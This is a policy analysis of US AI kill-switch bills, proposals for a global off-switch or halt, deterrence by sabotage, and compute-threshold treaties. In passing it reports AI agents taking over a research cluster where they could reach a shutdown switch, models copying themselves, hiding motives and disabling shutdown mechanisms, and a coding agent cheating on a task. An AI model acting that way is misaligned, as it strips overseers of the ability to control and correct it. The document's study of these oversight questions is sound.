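| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Homeland Security orders a company to restrict or shut down a model | After an incident | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The company must build a switch and decides when to use it | During an emergency | One senator's objection blocked it on 16 September |
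| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | The government gets access to new models | 45 days before release | A Republican objection blocked it around the end of September |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Developers publish risk plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits | During development and deployment | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Companies owe a duty of care, and Washington can block unsafe models | Before release | Still a draft in mid-September |
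| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on advanced AI and a new federal department | Before development | Unveiled on 23 September |

In early December, none of them had become law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected little movement on theirs. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

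A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but leave the company in charge of it. That avoids political interference, and the company's engineers can usually act faster than an official. But a switch doesn't help if the company doesn't notice the danger, and OpenAI's staff didn't on 27 June. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky did so and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. It is still unclear how many senators would vote for the bill.

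Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government 45 days to look at a model before the public can use it. In August, Warner and four other Democrats had complained of opaque standards and unpredictable decisions in the administration's voluntary pre-release reviews (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). With a fixed period, companies would at least know what to expect. But the bill would also delay every release, including harmless ones, and it would miss a model that, like OpenAI's research model, does its damage before anyone plans to release it. Warner intends to keep pushing the bill (Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026)).

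The FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have licensed private verifiers check AI developers, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments among the bill's requirements, but lists no power to stop a model. Verifiers could gather the evidence for a stop order. But they would depend on developers for business, so the licensing body would have to be willing to remove lenient verifiers. A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

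The Senate negotiators' draft comes closer to a licence, since it would let the federal government block the release of an unsafe model. It would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to let the government, rather than companies, set binding standards, and to leave states free to go further. The draft appears to meet only the first demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, provided the law guards against political favouritism.

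Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, by which it means AI far beyond human ability. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Banning such systems in advance avoids having to stop one that may be cleverer than its overseers. But a ban requires a legal test for a technology that may not yet exist, and on its own this one would stop only developers within reach of American law.

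A newer proposal may replace some of these. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a broad bipartisan measure (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

### The objections, and how well the sponsors answer them

Paul's main worry was that an open-ended mandate would spread through the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, agrees. The House bill largely answers this objection with its cost and revenue tests, which would exempt almost every maker of medical software. Its triggers are a bigger problem. A coding agent that cheats on a customer's task is pursuing an unintended goal, so an official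 could call it a loss-of-control scenario. The sponsors can reply that any order must be proportionate. That requirement limits what the secretary may do to the company, but still lets the secretary intervene in thousands of trivial cases. Requiring a realistic path to serious harm would narrow the triggers without making officials wait for the harm.

Recent events support the fear of political abuse. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with hacking abilities comparable to Fable's. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as vindication of the Pentagon's decision to stop working with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that label in September by two votes to one, but a court in California had found that a parallel label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. R Street's *The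 Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off an AI laboratory every time someone reports a vulnerability.

Lieu answers that the country needs a clear process because the government has already shown that it will improvise. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* similarly criticizes the June order, calling export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. The House bill would improve on export control by requiring a finding, a report to Congress and access to a court. But the report has no deadline, and the bill exempts the company's nonpublic information from disclosure. The bill also would not stop a president from using export law again. A drafter who fears abuse should close that route too, because a future administration could otherwise choose whichever power has fewer safeguards.

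Shutting down a widely used model would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. CEPA argues that the June order harmed network defenders, who had been using the models to find weaknesses before attackers did. A hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent cases could suffer worse harm. The bill's provisions for backups and earlier versions are sensible, but the secretary only has to consider them. It would be safer to require companies to rehearse the switch to a backup, and to require officials to name the critical services at risk before they order a full shutdown. Some businesses have begun writing kill-switch terms into their contracts with AI suppliers without waiting for Congress.

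Security specialists worry that an off-switch would give attackers a new target. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1990s US government plan to put an encryption chip in telephones and hold copies of the keys. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip, and the plan collapsed. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a switch could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

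The comparison is only partly fair. The bill requires a company to be able to turn off its own servers, which any competent operator can already do. It gives the government no key or remote control. An intruder with enough access to misuse the switch could probably cause an outage without it. Still, a single control that stops everything at once makes the intruder's job easier, and a forged government order might fool a hurried engineer. Companies could reduce both risks by requiring two people to approve a shutdown and by confirming each order through a separate channel.

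The bill's sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but public support does not ensure that the switch would work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster in July and could have accessed a switch located on it, so the controls need to be on separate machines that the agents cannot log in to.

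## Deciding whether to build a global off-switch

A shutdown power like those in the congressional bills applies only within the United States. Governments that want to be able to stop dangerous AI work everywhere would have to build an off-switch together. Building one does not commit them to using it, as MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian MPs (openparliament.ca).

The argument for building one now has four premises:

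1. Some AI development could cause irreversible harm.
2. One country's law cannot stop that development elsewhere.
3. The capacity to halt takes years to build.
4. The capacity is worth its cost even if nobody ever uses it.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about irreversible harm requires only that such harm be a real possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe five routes to a catastrophe that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. AI systems could seize power, or people could use AI to seize it. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting powerful AI. Repeated disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over decisions until they no longer had control. These routes rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had a 2% chance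 and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. But nobody can measure such chances, and a halt would not protect equally well against all five. For example, a dispute over who was breaking the halt could itself lead to war.

The premise about national law is true of statutes but less true of supply chains, because a country that controls the supply of advanced chips can slow other countries down without their consent. MIRI also thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, if it were confident that its rivals' systems were not yet dangerous, and use the pause as leverage for a global one. That pause would have to be short, since the philosopher Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that any developer's lead over the others is a small number of months.

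MIRI's estimates of how long an off-switch would take to build have varied. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the full report by MIRI's technical governance team, says it would probably take "months or more". The 2026 summary says it could take years. The longer estimate seems more realistic for a system that lets rivals check one another, given that the EU needed more than three years to pass a law for its own members. A crude domestic halt could be much faster, since the June export order took two models offline within hours. The delay also counts against the plan to some extent, because dangerous AI could arrive before the switch is finished.

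The last premise is that an off-switch has option value, because an option is worth having when you expect to learn more before deciding whether to use it. Barnett and Scher add that the monitoring an off-switch requires would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, so people who doubt that AI will escape control could still support it. But a government could abuse the monitoring even if nobody ordered a halt, and whether the off-switch is worth building depends mostly on how likely that abuse is.

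### MIRI's four trajectories

Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and rate how much of each major risk each response involves. In the table, lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Trajectory | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and later use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
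| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies make most decisions, with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold each other back by threatening to attack AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI prefers the first trajectory because it is the only one that stops everyone from building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. A halt would last until researchers had solved that problem, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades. They do not expect the Light-Touch approach to last, because governments will want control once private companies can build systems that matter in war. They also doubt that defensive technology could offset the dangers of openly releasing very capable models, since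 biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against.

The US National Project has influential supporters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters also argue that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, so slowing development would slow safety work too.

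Barnett and Scher reply that the project would have to do seven difficult things: keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into lasting dominance and avoid a power grab at home. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be 48%. The same arithmetic also counts against a halt, which requires rivals to agree, find the chips, catch cheats and keep this up for perhaps decades.

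Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in a country's own interest. A country that wins the race gains a decisive advantage only if it can control the AI it has built, and racing makes that less likely. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when both sides hold back. Even with those payoffs, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better if its rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that inspections and penalties can change the payoffs, and that a country that holds back makes its rivals less likely to start racing. RAND has modelled the same choice as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks, which suggests that persuading governments of the danger could matter as much as penalties.

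MIRI's ratings follow mainly from its descriptions of the four trajectories, so the low ratings for a halt assume that the halt works. Barnett and Scher do acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. MIRI has since drafted a model treaty, but the treaty leaves open how development should resume after a halt.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

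Rivals might also restrain one another without a treaty. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Delaney reviews in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. They expect a great power to see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its own survival, whether or not the rival keeps control of the result. The threatened state could secretly disrupt the training, then attack the data centre's computers, and finally bomb the data centre or its power supply. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to start such a project. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

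Deterrence requires little trust and no shared institution, and an approximate version could arise by itself. But it works only if states can see into each other's projects and damage them in time. According to Barnett and Scher, the projects' security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival state. They also expect that, to make the threats reliable, countries would have to monitor each other so closely that the arrangement could end up resembling an off-switch.

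Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without large, visible data centres. They also worry that AI could make computer defences so strong that missiles would be states' only credible threat. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a forbidden training run was under way. They cannot tell whether deterrence is more dangerous than a race, which could also end in nuclear war, so they don't reject it.

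Other critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states would see the danger early enough to threaten anyone. Hendrycks and a co-author disagree in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They expect national security officials to understand the stakes, and think even allies would be alarmed if a country let AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight.

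A treaty would not necessarily remove the threat of force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That proposal, like MAIM, assumes that outsiders can spot dangerous progress and stop it in time. An agreement helps because inspectors can check a suspicion before anyone acts on it, and states know in advance which activities would provoke a response.

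### Resilience instead of a halt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want governments to concentrate on making society better able to withstand AI's harms. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the slow pace at which people and organisations adapt limits its effects more than its abilities do. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but the new drugs must still spend years in clinical trials. They would look for ways to make the trials faster and more efficient, rather than assume that AI will remove the obstacle or that the obstacle is permanent.

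They criticise campaigners who rely mainly on slowing AI's improvement. They think these campaigners assume, like many AI company leaders, that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. The 2026 authors accept that slowing down can buy valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when dangerous people have access to such models.

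Their evidence includes tests in which AI agents attempted open-ended research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is compatible with this because it concerned well-specified tasks. If AI keeps struggling with open-ended work, institutions will have more time to adapt and there will be less need for a halt. The researchers plan to repeat the tests, which is sensible because models are changing quickly.

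Resilience is worth funding under any of MIRI's trajectories. It helps with attacks on hospitals or banks, and it covers models that people have already downloaded, which a halt on new training would not. But it works best against harms that society can survive and learn from. If people permanently lost control of AI, they might have no chance to use what they had learned. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that several layers of defence make such a loss less likely, and that a plan relying on one global mechanism fails completely if that mechanism fails.

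### What a halt could cost

Bostrom makes the case that a halt would cost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if AI could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

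(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk, since waiting may make the launch safer. The next model gives the best time to wait, *t*, as

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under the formula is about nine years. A launch would then still carry a 19% risk of killing everyone, which most people would probably find shocking. If the risk starts at 10%, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once.

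These results depend on counting only the interests of people alive today. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs the risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and that the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth a year, as before. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if people wait about 22 years, until the AI risk is just under 1%. Under Bostrom's formula, with the same AI risk, it is best not to wait at all. If the other dangers were ten times as large, the wait that gives the best chance of survival would be only about 16 months. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes more generally that delay tends to reduce the total risk only when the risk from AI is high compared with the others.

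MIRI would also let many useful kinds of AI continue during a halt, including narrow systems for biology and medicine. This would preserve some of the benefits, although the largest gains Bostrom describes come from superintelligence itself. A short halt would also lead to fewer deaths than one would estimate from the daily death toll, because new treatments would still need trials and time to reach patients.

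A halt could also concentrate power. Bostrom warns that enforcing it might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarian government, and that an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilians to the military. Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse an off-switch, and rate the risk of lock-in as medium. They would reduce that risk through careful design and by having several countries share enforcement. MIRI adds that the danger is greater if one country already dominates AI when the halt begins. Shared control makes abuse harder, but if any member can veto the use of the switch, one member can block it in an emergency.

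Cheating becomes more attractive once everyone else has stopped, because even a small secret project could take the lead. Inspections can reveal violations, but somebody still has to punish them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties would need to be very strong and might have to apply to quite small violations. They admit that few concrete proposals exist, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Critics of a halt are right that this is a serious gap, because a government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world may be willing to accept sanctions.

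Ending a halt could be dangerous too. Bostrom and McAleese warn of an "overhang", in which hardware or algorithms improve while frontier development is stopped, so that AI advances suddenly afterwards. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do 243 times as much after five years. Lifting the halt in stages would reduce the jump, as would restricting algorithm research and chip production. But those restrictions would require more surveillance and enforcement, which would worsen the worry about concentrated power.

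Timing also matters, because if a halt came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that they needed. The researchers interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether fixed red lines would work, and one warned that setting them too early could hold back beneficial development. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, because researchers could then study the actual system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

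Such a pause may need part of an off-switch. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. They could hardly organise those inspections in the few weeks before a dangerous launch, so someone who accepts much of Bostrom's case against a long halt still has a reason to prepare for a short one.

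### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation shows why people who agree on the facts about chips and treaties may still disagree about a halt. All the numbers are made up. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a halt, *L* the loss if it happens, *D* the cost of delay and *s* the chance that the halt works, meaning that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Without a halt, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *D* + (1 − *s*) × *p* × *L*. The halt is better when

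*s* × *p* × *L* > *D*

If the loss is 100 units, the probability of catastrophe has to exceed these values:

| Chance that the halt works | Delay costs 5 units | Delay costs 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 25% | 100% |

Someone who shares MIRI's view that extinction is the likely outcome would choose a halt in almost every case in the table, but someone who puts the probability at 1% would reject it in all of them. A failed halt could increase the risk by driving work into secret programmes. If attempting a halt added three percentage points to the risk, the 10% in the middle row would rise to 16%.

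Building the switch can be worthwhile even when using it now is not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, with a 50% probability of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it is fairly safe, with a 2% probability. The average probability of catastrophe is 6.8%. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, delay would do 5, and a halt has a 50% chance of working, then halting now would prevent 3.4 units of expected harm and cause 5. But if a warning would reveal which case is true, governments could halt only in the dangerous one. There, a halt would prevent 25 units of expected harm and cause 5, a net gain of 20. Because that case has a 10% chance of being true, having the switch is worth 2 units today.

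If the warning came in time on only half of those occasions, the switch would be worth 1 unit. A 1% chance that it led to a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe would cancel that benefit, even before counting the cost of building it. MIRI itself says there may be no warning before a disaster. That gives people who already think the danger is high a reason to halt sooner, but for others it weakens the case for building a switch and waiting, because they would be paying for a switch without knowing when to use it.

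## Deciding what a global halt would forbid

A government that wants a halt, or only the ability to order one later, has to say which activities it would stop. The six main candidates are large training runs, further training of existing models, running models for users, research that makes training cheaper, the release of weights, and chip production. A ban that covers too little leaves developers another route to the same capabilities, but one that covers too much would deprive people of useful medical and scientific tools for little gain in safety.

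### Six possible targets

Most proposals begin with large training runs, which need far more chips than running the finished model does. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives another reason to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. A government that later deleted every copy could not prove to a rival that it had done so, because ordinary training leaves copies and intermediate versions on many machines.

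A ban only on new models would let companies keep improving the ones they have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

A ban on running models would burden the public most. Barnett thinks it would be necessary only if a model could cause a catastrophe or help build one that could. Authorities would then have to monitor even small clusters of chips, so he considers it far less burdensome never to train such a model. A ban on releasing weights is also less burdensome, but it can't undo an earlier release. Limits on research and chip production work more slowly, by keeping the other bans enforceable for longer.

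### Which tools are ready

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 tools that a halt might use and rates how ready the technology is. By its ratings, 15 face no technical obstacle, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, setting a compute threshold and limiting the release of weights. Another 12 need significant work, such as securing weights against theft and defining which research to prohibit. The other eight have no working prototype. They include controls built into chips, monitoring of consumer computers, and models that nobody can retrain for a new purpose.

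They then compare five plans. Their own two are a late response to an emergency and a moratorium on chip production. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit superintelligence for two decades, and *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. The last is *Superintelligence Strategy*, the plan for deterrence by threatened sabotage.

| Plan | What authorities must be able to restrict | Main tools and their readiness |
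|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Training and research, and perhaps further training and running of existing models | Monitoring at data centres (high); research bans (medium); consumer computers, if necessary (low) |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Production of new AI chips | Verified factory shutdowns (high); control of equipment and materials (medium) |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training, by licence, and dangerous capabilities such as self-improvement | Compute thresholds (high); capability thresholds (medium) |
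| *Keep the Future Human* | The compute that developers use to create a system | Controls built into chips (low) |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rivals' projects, and access by rogue groups | Espionage (high); security of weights and algorithms (medium) |

All five depend on control over computing hardware. A "high" rating means only that the technology works, not that China or the United States would allow the inspections.

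The chip moratorium looks easiest, since a factory closure is hard to fake. Barnett and colleagues think it could delay dangerous AI by decades even without a research ban, if governments acted soon enough. But they cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If it has grown at that rate since mid-2025, there is already about five times as much as there was then. A moratorium would leave existing chips running, and better algorithms would make them more useful every year.

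### Compute, capability or behaviour

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate its training compute before a run starts, and an inspector can check the total during the run. Its weakness, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues, is that compute does not measure capability and capability does not measure risk. A large weather model may be harmless, while a much smaller model trained on virus genomes may be dangerous.

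Capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* defines them as specific abilities that could make a model an unacceptable risk to society unless the developer adds safeguards. A treaty could, for instance, ban models that can copy themselves to new servers and resist attempts to remove them. But a developer can test for these abilities only after training the model, and Barnett warns that existing tests often miss important abilities. It is also unclear which specific thresholds to choose, according to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts.

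The third option is to forbid certain behaviour or uses. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. It names dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment but leaves governments to choose the prohibitions. Governments that disagree about superintelligence might still agree that no AI may break into a stranger's computers. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's agents would have broken it before the company's staff understood what was happening. Rules about behaviour are useful for deciding when to shut a system down or punish its developer, but enforcement may come too late if the first violation does irreversible harm.

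Drafters can combine a compute threshold that decides which projects need permission, tests that show whether the threshold is still low enough, and an emergency shutdown triggered by forbidden behaviour.

### The limits in two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), both start from compute.

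| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | AI systems above 10²⁴ operations | Training runs above 10²⁴, and further training above 10²³ |
| Supervision | Above 10²¹: developers must show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits | Above 10²²: inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Existing models above the ban | No exemption | People may keep running them |
| Research into cheaper training | No ban | Banned or controlled |
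| Changes to the limits | Conference at least once a year | At any time; urgent changes last 30 days unless the governing council approves them |

The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for stricter duties, and the 2024 model in the earlier example used 36 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They would have preferred to limit capability, but no one can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. Numerical limits also leave less room for argument. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons instead of trying to define which tests were too dangerous.

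Both treaties also ban superintelligence itself. Miotti defines it as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains, much as the Sanders–Casar bill does. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. Their draft avoids the need for such a test by legally presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

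The biggest practical difference is how the proposals treat existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Miotti's text prohibits possessing or using such models. Read literally, it would require governments to take widely used chatbots offline and remove open-weight models from private computers. Scher and colleagues accept that this is infeasible and instead try to stop people from substantially improving those models.

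Their draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, the 16 chips perform

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

An unmonitored cluster would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days, 10²³ in six months and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days for the lowest limit and two years for the highest, because they assume less idle time and less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. Training a forbidden new model on such a cluster would therefore be slow, taking two to five years. The limit on further training would be much easier to break, because the same cluster could reach it in ten weeks to six months.

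### How a fixed limit decays

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a fixed limit permits what used to take

limit × *r*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year, the historical rate. After three years, developers could then stay within a 10²⁴-operation limit and train a model that would have required 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start, which is close to the compute used for the 2024 model.

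The true rate is probably higher. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is the most useful current estimate because it tries to include the later stages of training, which most others leave out.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ limit permits after three years, in starting-year compute | Limit needed to stay as strict | Time for 16 chips to reach that new limit |
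|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²³ | 7½ months |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 10× | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 1.8 days |
| 50× | 1.25 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 21 minutes |

If the rate were tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall below today's supervision threshold within three years, and the 16-chip exemption could no longer be justified. A twofold rate would give drafters time to adjust.

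Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a rate of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about six overall and nine among the most efficient models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches the figure in its title by giving more weight to some capability levels than others. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and tests of ability go out of date quickly, so these calculations often rest on a handful of models. Models may also do worse at real work than their test scores suggest, which would make progress look faster than it is.

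*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt that a capped world would see tenfold gains. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as developers use more compute. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A cap that stopped developers from scaling up would therefore also stop some of the gains, though how much is uncertain because the study extrapolates from experiments far smaller than any frontier run. But Ho points out that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho credits better data, and a cap would not stop gains of that kind.

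Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the historical rate. A yearly conference like Miotti's could take months to respond to such a jump, so the power to lower a limit at once seems necessary.

### Restricting research

Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. If those restrictions cut the yearly gain in efficiency from tenfold to 1.5-fold, then after three years a developer could build, within a limit of 10²⁴ operations, what would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations at the start, rather than 10²⁷.

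Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods of training across many sites, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. The draft would still permit work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, materials science and climate modelling, if that work did not advance general abilities.

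The authors call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, and the objections are serious. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that violates free speech. Useful research can be hard to separate from dangerous research. The transformer came out of work on machine translation, which a regulator would probably have approved as a narrow application. A ban on more efficient chips would also raise the cost of the AI that remained legal.

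Without any restriction on research, though, governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit until it covered ordinary computers. Supporters of a long halt therefore have to choose between policing a fairly small group of specialists and eventually policing everyone's hardware. Policing specialists is less intrusive, but it will achieve much less if AI can do the research.

### Ways around the limits

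Developers could undermine any rule based on the size of a cluster by spreading training over many small sites. In one simulation, MIRI found that a rich and determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold this way, though at great expense. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a broader objection from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of such systems. That seems overstated for now. The largest decentralised runs that the paper describes produced models of up to 10 billion weights, a fortieth of the size of the 2024 model, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. Whistleblowers and limits on unregistered chips would also make a secret project riskier. But Mueller's objection will become stronger if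 dangerous models keep needing less compute.

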